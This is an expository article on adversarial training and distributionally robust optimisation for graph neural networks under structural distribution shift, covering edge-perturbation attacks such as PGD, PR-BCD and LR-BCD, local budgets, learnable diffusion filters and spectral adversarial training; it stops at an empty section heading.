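# Adversarial training and distributionally robust optimisation for graph neural networks under structural shift

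## Graph neural networks, structural shift and training for the worst case

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of things, called nodes, and the links between them, such as papers and citations, accounts and payments, or atoms and chemical bonds. The network computes a representation of each node by combining the node's own features with those of its neighbours, then uses that representation to make predictions. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes GNNs as the default models for relational data, with mature uses in recommendation, molecular modelling, traffic forecasting and power systems. Because the predictions depend on the links, accuracy often falls under structural shift, which is a difference between the pattern of links in the training data and the pattern in the data the model is used on.

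Adversarial training and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) both train a model for the worst case instead of the average one. Adversarial training perturbs the graph or its features, within a limit, to raise the current model's loss, and fits the model to the perturbed version. DRO minimises the worst expected loss over a set of probability distributions. Adversarial training became well known for its use on images, while DRO has its roots in statistics, operations research and control theory (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024). Both are more complicated on graphs because nodes are not separate examples, and editing one edge can change the representation of every node within a few steps of it.

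### Graphs and message passing

A graph with $n$ nodes has an $n \times n$ adjacency matrix $A$, whose entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. The sum of a node's row is its degree, the number of edges it has. The matrix $X$ holds the node features, one row per node. In a citation graph, a row of $X$ might record which words a paper contains.

A GNN processes these matrices in layers, and nearly all designs share one scheme, message passing. *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning* (2026) gives the general form of a layer:

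$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{Upd}^{(k)}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \mathrm{Agg}^{(k)}\big\{\phi^{(k)}(h_v^{(k-1)}, h_u^{(k-1)}, e_{uv}) : u \in N(v)\big\}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after layer $k$, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's row of features. The function $\phi$ forms a message from each neighbour $u$ in the neighbourhood $N(v)$, using the features $e_{uv}$ of the connecting edge if there are any. Agg pools the messages in a way that ignores their order, for example by a sum or a mean. Upd combines the pooled message with the node's previous representation. After two layers, a node's representation depends on everything within two steps of it.

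The graph convolutional network (GCN), used in most experiments on robustness, is a simple graph neural network. Each layer takes a weighted average over a node and its neighbours, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and applies a non-linear function. This matrix is the same at every node, so a trained GCN can run on a graph of any size or shape, including one quite unlike its training graph.

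In node-level prediction, a classifier labels each node from its final representation, for example with the topic of a paper. Graph-level prediction first pools the representations of all the nodes, a step called the readout, and then outputs one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule inhibits bacterial growth. Graph-level data sets usually contain many separate graphs, but node-level data sets often contain just one, which leaves little evidence about how other graphs might look.

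Node-level studies also differ in whether the test nodes are available during training. In transductive learning the training graph includes the test nodes without their labels, while in inductive learning the test nodes are unseen until test time. Cora, CiteSeer and Pubmed, the small citation graphs used for many results in this field, are transductive benchmarks by design. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) showed that a transductive model could be perfectly robust to later edge edits by storing the clean training graph and restoring it before every prediction. Such a model would have learned nothing about resisting edits, and this method fails when the test nodes are unseen during training.

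### How added neighbours flip a prediction

A small example shows how the links carry weight. Suppose a node scores +1, each of its $d$ neighbours also scores +1, and a layer takes the mean over the node and its neighbours. The sign of the mean is the prediction. Someone now attaches $k$ new neighbours that each score −1. The mean becomes

$$\frac{1 + d - k}{1 + d + k},$$

which turns negative once $k$ exceeds $d + 1$. With three original neighbours, four additions bring the mean to zero and the fifth flips the sign. With one original neighbour, three additions are enough. Low-degree nodes are therefore easier to flip.

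Real scores vary in size, which can let an attacker flip a node with fewer edges. If the new neighbour scores −5 instead of −1, a single edge flips the node with three neighbours. The result also depends on the layer's design. If the layer adds the node's own score to the average of its neighbours' scores, the original example gives $2d/(d+k)$, which is never negative, however many −1 neighbours the attacker adds.

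Experiments on trained networks agree with the arithmetic on degree but differ on how fragile nodes are overall. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) reports testing every possible single-edge change at every node of Cora and Citeseer against a two-layer GCN. Most nodes switched predicted class under at least one change, including a Cora node with twelve neighbours whose whole two-step neighbourhood shared its label. Adding an edge flipped the prediction for more nodes than deleting one. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found that the number of changes needed to flip a node's prediction rises with its degree, but many nodes needed fewer than half as many changes as they had neighbours.

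The more recent figures are lower. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-ran seven attacks under one protocol. With one edge change per target after training, the strongest attack flipped a GCN's predictions for 32% of the targeted nodes on Cora and 35% on Citeseer. Two differences probably explain much of the gap from 2021. First, the attackers had the training data but not the target model's parameters, so they chose the edge using a substitute model and did not try every option. Second, the targets deliberately included the ten highest-degree nodes among those the model classified correctly. In tests where the attacker altered the graph before training, misclassification rates on such nodes were only 0.05 to 0.28, even without any defence. Ngo and colleagues argue that older evaluations overstated the fragility of GNNs because they mostly picked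 targets by the model's confidence.

### Kinds of structural shift

A graph's links can change without an attacker. *Matcha* (Bao, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) defines structural shift as a difference between the training and test graphs in the joint distribution of the adjacency matrix and the labels. This definition is broad, and five kinds of shift recur in the literature.

Degree shift is a change in how many neighbours nodes have. Bao and colleagues give the example of a shop that trains a model on customers in a mature market and then opens in a new country, where customers have few purchases in common so far. Size shift is a change in the number of nodes, as when a model trained on small molecules is applied to large ones. Density shift is a change in the share of possible links that exist, in the whole graph or among one node's neighbours.

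Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a label, and heterophily is the opposite. A node's homophily is the fraction of its neighbours that share its label, and averaging this over all nodes gives a measure for the graph. If the labels are occupations, a professional network such as LinkedIn is likely to score higher than Pinterest, so a model trained on one and applied to the other undergoes homophily shift. The fifth kind is a shift in community position, which can arise within a single graph when the labelled nodes all come from one region. For example, web crawlers start from some page and follow links outward, so the known pages cluster around the start. Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, where they also build test splits from nodes' popularity, locality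 and density.

The kinds of structural shift are hard to vary one at a time. Average degree equals density times the number of other nodes, so doubling a graph's size roughly doubles the average degree if density stays the same, or roughly halves the density if average degree stays the same. Shifts can also do more damage together than separately. In *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026), a model trained on random graphs kept its test error below 0.05 when the graph sizes changed. When half the test graphs were then replaced with graphs from an altered random-graph model, error on the replacements rose dramatically at the first alteration, while error on the remaining graphs hardly changed. According to the paper, a new generating process is not necessarily hard at familiar sizes but becomes much harder at unfamiliar ones.

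Researchers now try to isolate the source of the shift when they evaluate methods. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tests twelve methods separately on shifts in degree, publication date and molecular scaffold (the core of a molecule's structure), using a protocol from the GOOD benchmark.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

These shifts can also be divided into covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same, and concept shift, where that relation changes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts*, apply both terms to graphs by treating the pair $(A, X)$ as the input. Covariate shift is then a change in $P(A, X)$, and concept shift a change in $P(Y \mid A, X)$ or in $P(A, X \mid Y)$, where $Y$ stands for the labels. Their example of covariate shift is a change in graph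 size. Homophily shift is a kind of concept shift, and *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) treats it as the usual structural form, since it alters what a link indicates about a label. The same survey describes the scheme as limiting for graphs that evolve over time.

The type of shift limits what any training method can achieve. Under pure covariate shift, one rule is correct on both graphs, and a model could in principle learn it. Under concept shift, the old rule is wrong on the new graph, and without new labels a model can at best rely on whatever has stayed stable.

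For homophily shift, the node's own features can be that stable part. *Explaining and Adapting Graph Conditional Shift* (Zhu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) showed that if homophily alone changes, the relation between a node's own features $x$ and its label, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The relation between the label and the GNN's internal representation $h$, $P(y \mid h)$, does change, because the GNN computes $h$ by averaging in the node's neighbours. A network that ignores the edges therefore faces no shift.

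### The two-community experiment

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Invariant Representations of Graph Neural Networks via Cluster Generalization*, demonstrated the effect on synthetic graphs. They created 1,000 nodes, 500 with each of two labels, and drew 50 features per node from one of two Gaussian distributions according to the label. They linked same-label pairs and different-label pairs at random, with a probability of 0.5% for one type of pair and 0.05% for the other. After training GNNs on 20 labelled nodes per class, they tested them on graphs in which the 0.5% probability fell step by step to 0.25% and the 0.05% probability rose to 0.3%, while the feature distributions stayed the same. Accuracy fell significantly for all four GNN designs tested.

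The text of the paper assigns the 0.5% to pairs from different communities. This looks like a slip, since two communities normally have more links inside than between them. Read that way, a node starts with about 2.5 neighbours of its own label and 0.25 of the other, and ends with about 1.25 and 1.5. Homophily falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.45, while the two probabilities add up to 0.55% at both ends and the average degree stays at about 2.75. The experiment is thus a nearly pure case of homophily shift. (On the literal reading homophily rises from about 0.1 to 0.55, and the neighbours lose their information just the same.)

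Bao and colleagues derived a formula for almost this setting that shows where the accuracy goes. Two classes have feature centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with unit noise, every node has degree $d$ and homophily $h$, and a single layer adds $\gamma$ times the neighbours' average to the node's own features. For a classifier fitted on a graph where neighbours mostly agree, the expected accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{d+\gamma^2}}\,\big(1+\gamma(2h-1)\big)\,\lVert\mu\rVert\right),$$

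where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The square root reflects noise: more neighbours give a steadier average. The factor $2h-1$ reflects agreement: it is 1 if all neighbours share the node's label, 0 if they are uninformative and negative if most of them disagree. On a given graph the best weight is $\gamma = d(2h-1)$, which comes to 6 for degree 10 and homophily 0.8. The table gives the accuracy for three fixed weights when $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1$.

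| Graph at test time | γ = 0 (edges ignored) | γ = 1 | γ = 6 (best for the first row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 10, homophily 0.8 | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| Degree 2, homophily 0.8 | 84% | 90% | 85% |
| Degree 10, homophily 0.5 | 84% | 83% | 68% |
| Degree 10, homophily 0.2 | 84% | 65% | 11% |

The weight that performs best on the training graph degrades most when homophily falls. The drop comes from the mismatch between that weight and the shifted graph rather than from heterophily itself, since a weight of −6 would bring the last row back to 98%.

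Trained networks behave similarly, though less drastically. Zhu and colleagues compared GNNs with a plain network on two-community graphs. On the training graph, the GNNs made almost no errors and the plain network had an error rate of about 20%, but the GNNs lost this advantage as heterophily rose at constant density. Bao and colleagues trained a GNN with learnable neighbour weights at homophily 0.8 and measured 73.6% accuracy at 0.2. A fall in degree from 10 to 2 did less harm, with accuracy at 86.5%. When they re-tuned only the neighbour weights on the unlabelled test graph, accuracy after the homophily shift recovered to 89.7%, so the information remained and the old weights had been blurring it.

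Two-community models fix one level of homophily for the whole graph, whereas in real graphs it varies from node to node, as *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) points out. The paper's attempt to use structural perturbations to detect the nodes most affected by a shift did only marginally better than a baseline that used no structure.

### An attacker's edges and a natural shift

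Bazhenov and colleagues treat attacks and natural shifts as different in kind, not just in size. They class attacks as artificial shift and natural shifts as real-world shift, and the numerical results support this distinction.

An adversarial attack needs few edges because the attacker chooses them deliberately. Xia and colleagues added random edges to Cora equal to 75% of those already there, close to 4,000, and a GCN trained on the original graph still classified 72.4% of test nodes correctly. In the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, one well-chosen edge per target caused the model to misclassify almost a third of the targets. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the second counts only nodes that the model had classified correctly before the attack, but the difference in scale is clear.

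In a natural shift, no adversary chooses which edges to change, and many edges change together. The two-community graph starts with about 1,370 edges. Matching the edge counts of the final test graph would take at least 620 or so deletions and as many additions, about 1,250 changes in total. Training a model to withstand changes to 5% of the edges prepares it for about 70 changes. This training might still help against the larger shift by teaching the model to depend less on neighbouring nodes in general, but the definition of the attack doesn't guarantee that, so it has to be tested experimentally.

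### The common objective

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Both worst-case families replace that average with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(A,X,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(A,X), y)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the GNN, $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set, which Kuhn and colleagues and much of the DRO literature call the ambiguity set. The inner maximisation searches $\mathcal{U}$ for the case with the highest loss under the current parameters, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. The methods differ mainly in what $\mathcal{U}$ contains.

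In adversarial training on edges, each $Q$ in the set is a single perturbed graph, with no probabilities involved. Gosch and colleagues include every graph that an attacker can reach from the training graph by inserting or deleting edges within a budget, which may apply to the whole graph, to each node or to both. Kuhn and colleagues class such problems as robust optimisation, and note that this approach can be overly conservative because it treats every member of the set equally, however implausible.

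In Wasserstein DRO, the uncertainty set is a ball of probability distributions around the training data. It contains every distribution reachable by moving probability mass at no more than a fixed transport cost. *Distributionally Robust Semi-Supervised Learning Over Graphs* (Sadeghi, Ma and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to GNNs. Its transport cost measures changes in the node features, and the adjacency matrix stays fixed, so the ball contains no structural shift.

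In group DRO, the uncertainty set contains mixtures of predefined groups, such as low-degree and high-degree nodes. The loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The set can represent a large structural shift if the training data already contain a group that resembles the shifted data.

If the budget or the radius of the ball is zero, or there is only one group, the uncertainty set has a single element and the objective reduces to ERM. Otherwise, the choice of set affects which model is best. If the set contains all four graphs in the table, the weight with the best worst case of the three is $\gamma = 0$, at 84%, which gives a network that does not use the graph. If it contains only the first two, so that degree may shift but homophily may not, the best choice is $\gamma = 1$, with at least 90%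 on either graph. ERM on the first graph alone would select $\gamma = 6$.

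## Adversarial training on edges: the algorithm

The uncertainty set of adversarial training on edges is too large to search completely, so training alternates between two approximate steps. An attack searches for a perturbed graph on which the current model has a high loss, and a gradient step then lowers the loss on that graph. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version that uses gradient-based optimisation to choose the edges. Later work still alternates between these steps but changes the attack, the budget and the kind of GNN.

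### One training iteration

Gosch and colleagues give the procedure in full. One epoch is one update of the weights, computed on the whole graph:

1. For the first ten epochs, train on the clean graph.
2. From then on, attack the current model with 20 steps of gradient search. The result is a perturbed training graph within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed graph and update the weights once.
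4. Attack the validation graph in the same way, and save the weights if the loss on it is the lowest so far.
5. Discard the perturbed graphs and return to step 2. Stop after 3,000 epochs, or after 200 without improvement.

The warm-up epochs are meant to keep training stable. The weights are random at the start, so an attack would exploit weaknesses unrelated to the task. After the warm-up, the algorithm restarts the attack in every epoch because each update changes which edges do the most damage. A model trained on one fixed perturbed graph would only have to fit that graph, and an attacker could choose other edges. The algorithm also attacks the validation graph when selecting which version of the model to keep, because selecting by clean validation loss could favour a version that is accurate but fragile.

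The attack needs labels because it works by raising the loss, but only 20 nodes per class are labelled in these experiments. Following earlier work, Gosch and colleagues first train an ordinary model and use its predictions as labels for the remaining training nodes, a technique called self-training. The loss in steps 2 and 3 then covers every node in the training graph.

Xu and colleagues use a similar loop, also with 20 attack steps per iteration, but with no warm-up and a different loss. They doubled the hidden units of their GCN from 16 to 32 to give it more capacity for the harder task, and training needed 1,000 iterations instead of the usual 200.

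### From edges to probabilities and back

On images, the inner maximisation is fairly easy. The gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, and the attack changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. An edge can't change slightly, since it is either present or absent. The attack must instead choose which edges to insert or delete, and every pair of nodes is a candidate. A graph with $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 3.9 million for Cora-ML, a citation graph with 2,810 nodes. An attacker who may flip 399 pairs, about 5% of the number of edges, can choose among more than $10^{1700}$ graphs.

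The formula of a GNN, however, accepts any number in the adjacency matrix, including 0.3. Xu and colleagues use this to turn the search into a continuous problem. They describe the changes by a matrix $P$ of the same size as $A$, so that the perturbed graph is

$$\tilde{A} = A + (\mathbf{1} - 2A)\odot P,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a matrix of ones and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If nodes $u$ and $v$ have no edge, the new entry is $P_{uv}$; if they have one, it is $1 - P_{uv}$. Setting $P_{uv}$ to 1 therefore flips the pair, and setting it to 0 leaves it alone. The relaxation allows $P_{uv}$ to take any value in $[0,1]$, which one can read as the probability of flipping the pair. The loss then has a gradient with respect to all the pairs at once.

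Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats two operations on $P$. First it takes a step in the direction that raises the model's loss, which gives a matrix $S$. This step may push entries outside $[0,1]$ or push their sum over the global budget $\Delta$. The projection then replaces $S$ with the nearest matrix that respects both limits. Xu and colleagues proved that this matrix has a simple form:

$$P_{uv} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(S_{uv} - \mu)$$

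If the clipped entries already sum to at most $\Delta$, then $\mu$ is zero. Otherwise, $\mu$ is the value that brings their sum down to $\Delta$, which the algorithm approximates by bisection. For example, if three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and the budget $\Delta$ is 1, then $\mu$ is 0.35 and the projected values are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.

After the last step, the attack has to convert the probabilities $P_{uv}$ into whole edge changes. It flips each pair at random with probability $P_{uv}$, repeats the draw 20 times, rejects any graph that exceeds the budget and keeps the most damaging of the rest. The rejection is necessary because the projection limits only the expected number of changes. For example, with a budget of 2, the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 pass the projection unchanged because they add up to 2, but all three pairs flip in 21.6% of draws.

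### The loss that guides the attack

In an attack on a set of images, each image has its own perturbation budget, but the nodes of a graph all share a global budget, so the attacker also has to choose which nodes to target. This choice depends on the loss that the attack maximises. Xu and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is $-\log p$ for a node whose correct class has predicted probability $p$. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) showed that cross-entropy works poorly as the attack's loss when the budget is small compared with the number of nodes. It often rose under attack while accuracy stayed the same.

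With two classes, the cross-entropy rises at a rate of $1-p$ as the score of the correct class falls, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. For a node on the decision boundary, the rate is 0.5. For a node that the model already misclassifies by a margin of 3, $p$ is about 0.05 and the rate is 0.95. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore gains most by making wrong predictions more wrong, which does not lower the model's accuracy. When Geisler and colleagues attacked a one-layer GCN on the Pubmed citation graph with a budget of 1% of the edges, the cross-entropy attack used much of the budget on nodes that were already misclassified.

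Their alternative is the tanh margin,

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\Big),$$

where $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ and $c^*$ is the correct class. Its slope is 1 at the boundary and about 0.01 at a margin of 3 in either direction, so the attack concentrates on nodes whose prediction is close to flipping.

A simpler remedy would be to keep cross-entropy but leave misclassified nodes out of the loss. Geisler and colleagues found that this more than tripled the strength of an attack that adds edges greedily, but hardly improved PGD. They suggest this is partly because nodes oscillate around the decision boundary. Once a node crosses the boundary, it stops contributing to the gradient, the next projection lowers the probabilities of the edges that moved it, and it can cross back. The tanh margin still has a slope just past the boundary, so the attack keeps pushing the node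 farther, making it less likely to cross back.

Gosch and colleagues use the tanh margin both to attack the model and to update it. The two steps therefore optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, and nodes near the decision boundary have the most influence on the update as well as on the attack.

### PR-BCD: one random block at a time

PGD stores a value in memory for every pair of nodes. On Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes, such an attack needs around 20 GB. On the arXiv citation graph, which has about 169,000 nodes, a single dense matrix takes 115 GB before the attack computes any gradient.

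Geisler and colleagues avoid the full matrix with projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). The attack draws a random block of $b$ pairs and treats all other entries of $P$ as zero. It takes a gradient step on the block and projects the result onto the global budget, as PGD does. It then replaces the pairs at zero with new random pairs and keeps the positive ones. If more than half of the block is positive, it drops the pairs with the lowest values so that half of the block can be resampled. After a set number of rounds, the attack stops sampling and fine-tunes the remaining pairs with a shrinking step size. Finally, it draws several graphs from the probabilities and returns the best, as *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes.

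Memory use now grows with the size of the block instead of the square of the number of nodes. Gosch and colleagues use blocks of 500,000 pairs for most graphs, which is about an eighth of the pairs in Cora-ML. For arXiv they use 3 million, which is only 0.02% of its 14 billion pairs, so most pairs in a large graph are never sampled. An attack can still succeed because it needs only some damaging edges, not the best ones. On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD did about as well as dense PGD over a wide range of block sizes, and sometimes better. On larger graphs the block size mattered more, though extra rounds could make up for a small block.

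All these attacks are approximate. The graph they find has a loss no higher than the true worst case, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on its objective. The gap may be wider during training than in testing, since Gosch and colleagues use 20 attack steps for training and at least 400 for evaluation. Geisler and colleagues had left adversarial training with PR-BCD to future work because of its overhead.

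### Local budgets

PGD and PR-BCD limit only the total number of changes, so an attacker can concentrate them on a few nodes. Gosch and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, where the average degree is 5.68 and, by their count, a 5% budget allows 798 changes. This count seems to include each edge in both directions. *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists 7,981 edges for the same graph, which would allow 399 changes. Even 399 changes are enough to replace the entire neighbourhood of many nodes, because most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours.

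Attackers use this freedom. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with budgets of 10% and 25%, most of the nodes whose predictions flipped had received more edge changes than they originally had neighbours. Some of the same researchers had earlier found, on synthetic graphs, that changes on this scale usually alter a node's true class. If a paper loses all its links to physics and gains as many to biology, "biology" may be the right label, but adversarial training would keep the old one and penalise the model for responding to the new links.

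A local budget caps the number of changes at each node. Gosch and colleagues set it to half the node's degree, or a quarter on arXiv, rounded down. The rounding has a large effect on sparse graphs. A node with one neighbour gets a budget of zero, and a node with two or three gets a budget of one. On arXiv, nodes with fewer than four neighbours get a budget of zero. The rule therefore prevents direct changes to low-degree nodes, which are the easiest to flip, although changes further away can still affect them. The right budget depends on the application, and Gosch and colleagues acknowledge having no clear method for choosing it.

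### LR-BCD and its greedy projection

With only a global budget, the projection needs just one number $\mu$, but adding a separate limit at every node makes the exact projection hard to compute. Gosch and colleagues therefore replace it with a greedy rule, and call the resulting attack locally constrained randomised block coordinate descent (LR-BCD). The rule sorts the candidates by score and goes down the list, accepting each one that fits within what remains of the global budget and the local budgets of both its nodes.

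The table shows the choice of whole edges at the end of an attack, when every change counts as 1.

| Candidate | Score | Global budget of 2 only | Global budget of 2, local budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u,v) | 0.9 | accept | accept |
| (u,w) | 0.8 | accept | reject: u has no budget left |
| (w,x) | 0.3 | reject: global budget spent | accept |

Without local budgets, both changes fall on node u. Local budgets force the attack to spread its changes, so it includes a much weaker candidate elsewhere in the graph.

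In the earlier, relaxed steps, each candidate counts towards the budget only by its fractional value. The three values add up to 2.0, so all three candidates stay under the global budget alone. With a local budget of 1, (u,v) leaves node u with 0.1 of its budget. The published pseudo-code then drops (u,w), because its value of 0.8 exceeds what is left, and keeps (w,x).

The greedy rule is fast, since it spends most of its time sorting the block, but it can miss the best combination. Suppose the candidates are (u,v) at 0.9, (u,w) at 0.8 and (v,x) at 0.8, with the same budgets. The rule accepts (u,v), which rules out the other two, for a total of 0.9. Accepting the other two instead would have given 1.6. Gosch and colleagues tested the rule by running LR-BCD with unlimited local budgets on Cora-ML, where it was about as strong as PR-BCD. This supports the greedy approach in general, but the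 test doesn't cover this kind of failure, which can happen only when local budgets apply.

### Learnable diffusion

The design of a GNN determines how far it can adapt to the graphs the attack produces during training. In a GCN, node degrees fix the weights used to combine a node's features with those of its neighbours. If a node has three neighbours of the same degree as itself, each of the four gets a quarter of the weight. Node degrees also fix the weight of any edge an attacker adds. Training can change the matrix that the layer applies to the features, but not these weights.

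Gosch and colleagues instead combine adversarial training with GNNs that learn the mixing weights, a design they call learnable diffusion. Their main example is GPRGNN, from Chien, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network*. An ordinary neural network first processes each node's features separately, which gives a matrix $H$. The model then computes its scores as

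$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k L^k H, \qquad L = \mathring{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\mathring{D}^{-1/2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which links every node to itself, and $\mathring{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees including these self-links. Multiplying by $L$ once spreads information by one step, so $L^kH$ contains information from up to $k$ steps away. The learned coefficient $\gamma_k$ sets how much that distance counts. Gosch and colleagues use $K = 10$.

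Several other models are special cases with fixed coefficients. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the model does not use the edges. If only $\gamma_1$ is nonzero, it performs a single GCN-style averaging step. APPNP, another common GNN, uses $\gamma_k = \alpha(1-\alpha)^k$ for all but the last step, which gets $(1-\alpha)^K$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten steps, a node's own features get a weight of 0.1 and the tenth step gets 0.35, whether or not the edges are trustworthy. The weight $\gamma$ on the neighbours' average in the previous section's two-class example was a one-step version of these coefficients.

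The coefficients can also be negative, which changes what the filter preserves. Ignoring self-links and differences in degree, take $\gamma_0 = \gamma_1 = 0.5$. A node with value +1 keeps it if its neighbours average +1, but drops to 0 if they average −1. This is a low-pass filter, which preserves what neighbours have in common and suppresses their differences. With $\gamma_1 = -0.5$ the two results swap, giving a high-pass filter. Chien and colleagues proved that non-negative coefficients that sum to 1 always give a low-pass filter, provided at least one coefficient after $\gamma_0$ is positive. GCN and APPNP are therefore always low-pass filters, while GPRGNN can learn either kind.

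ChebNetII, the other learnable model that Gosch and colleagues tested, comes from He, Wei and Wen (2022), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Chebyshev Approximation, Revisited*. It replaces the powers of $L$ with Chebyshev polynomials $T_k$, which approximate smooth functions efficiently:

$$Z = \frac{c_0}{2}\,H + \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\,T_k(\hat{L})\,H, \qquad c_k = \sum_{i=0}^{K}\frac{2\gamma_i}{K+1}\,T_k(x_i)$$

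The points $x_i = \cos\frac{(2i+1)\pi}{2K+2}$ are the zeros of $T_{K+1}$. The matrix $\hat{L}$ is the negated normalised adjacency matrix without self-links, and the polynomials follow from $T_0 = I$, $T_1 = \hat{L}$ and $T_k = 2\hat{L}T_{k-1} - T_{k-2}$. Each $\gamma_i$ is the filter's value at $x_i$, so the model learns the filter's shape directly. The older ChebNet learned the polynomials' coefficients without constraints. He et al. found that it overfitted and scored 75.5% on Pubmed, below the simpler GCN's 79.2%.

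### The filters that training produces

Learnable coefficients can show how adversarial training changes a model. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on the Karate Club graph, a friendship network of 34 members of a university club, and plotted how strongly each node's output depended on every other node. The model almost ignored the edges after adversarial training without local budgets, but still used them when local budgets were included. Gosch and colleagues remark that the model trained without local budgets is very robust to changes in structure but not very useful as a GNN.

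The minimax objective should produce this result. In the two-class example, the best weight on the neighbours was zero once the uncertainty set included graphs with uninformative or misleading neighbours. A global budget alone allows such neighbourhoods into the set, and adding local budgets removes most of them.

The Karate Club result comes from one tiny graph, but the coefficients follow the same pattern on Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed with a training budget of 20%. Without local budgets, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ dominate, $\gamma_4$ plays a smaller part and the odd coefficients are close to zero. Chien and colleagues associated similar coefficients with graphs whose structure carries no information. According to Gosch and colleagues, the even steps mainly return a node's own information, which travels to a neighbour and back. This can only be part of the explanation, because GPRGNN's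 matrix includes self-links. If every node has degree $d$, a node's own share is $1/(d+1)$ after both one step and two, so the odd steps return just as much.

The choice of budget affects the filter the model learns as well as how much accuracy it keeps under attack. On Citeseer, ordinary training gives a low-pass filter, and training with PR-BCD gives a high-pass one. Training with LR-BCD keeps the filter low-pass but lets through a wider range of frequencies. The switch to high-pass under PR-BCD also occurs on Cora and Cora-ML.

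### Spectral adversarial training

Each attack in the loop above takes 20 gradient steps to produce one perturbed graph. Li and colleagues proposed a cheaper approximation, spectral adversarial training, which never searches over edges. It starts from the spectral decomposition of the normalised adjacency matrix, which breaks the matrix down into patterns. Each pattern consists of an eigenvector, with one value per node, and an eigenvalue that gives its strength. The method computes the decomposition once, keeps the $r$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues and replaces the graph with

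$$\hat{A}_r = U_r\Lambda_rU_r^\top,$$

where the columns of $U_r$ are the eigenvectors and the diagonal of $\Lambda_r$ holds the eigenvalues. Li and colleagues use 30 patterns for Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer and 150 for Pubmed. For the 2,485 nodes of their version of Cora, this leaves about 75,000 numbers to perturb instead of 3.1 million pairs.

Matrix perturbation theory justifies this. A small change $\Delta_A$ in a symmetric matrix shifts the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by about $u_i^\top\Delta_Au_i$, where $u_i$ is the corresponding eigenvector. In a plain adjacency matrix, a new edge between nodes $a$ and $b$ shifts $\lambda_i$ by about $2u_i(a)u_i(b)$. Changes to edges therefore change the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which are continuous and can be perturbed without relaxation or sampling.

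In each epoch, the method computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the eigenvectors and takes a single step of fixed length, $\delta_U = \varepsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert$. It does the same for the eigenvalues. The model then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}},$$

where the last two terms are the losses with perturbed eigenvectors and with perturbed eigenvalues. Li and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5. Compared with ordinary training, an epoch needs one extra gradient computation and two extra forward passes. The first term keeps the unperturbed low-rank graph in the objective, whereas Gosch and colleagues train only on perturbed graphs once the warm-up is over.

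This more efficient method has a less meaningful uncertainty set. The perturbed matrix generally doesn't correspond to any real graph, because it can assign a small positive or negative weight to every pair of nodes. The step length $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation but not the number of edges it represents, either in the whole graph or at any node. The uncertainty set also excludes the patterns that the method discards. Li and colleagues argue that this helps, because attacks tend to affect the patterns with small eigenvalues. But some of the robustness may then come from the truncation rather than the adversarial training. Their experiments include a suitable control, an existing defence that truncates the adjacency matrix without adversarial training.

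## How much protection edge-based adversarial training gives

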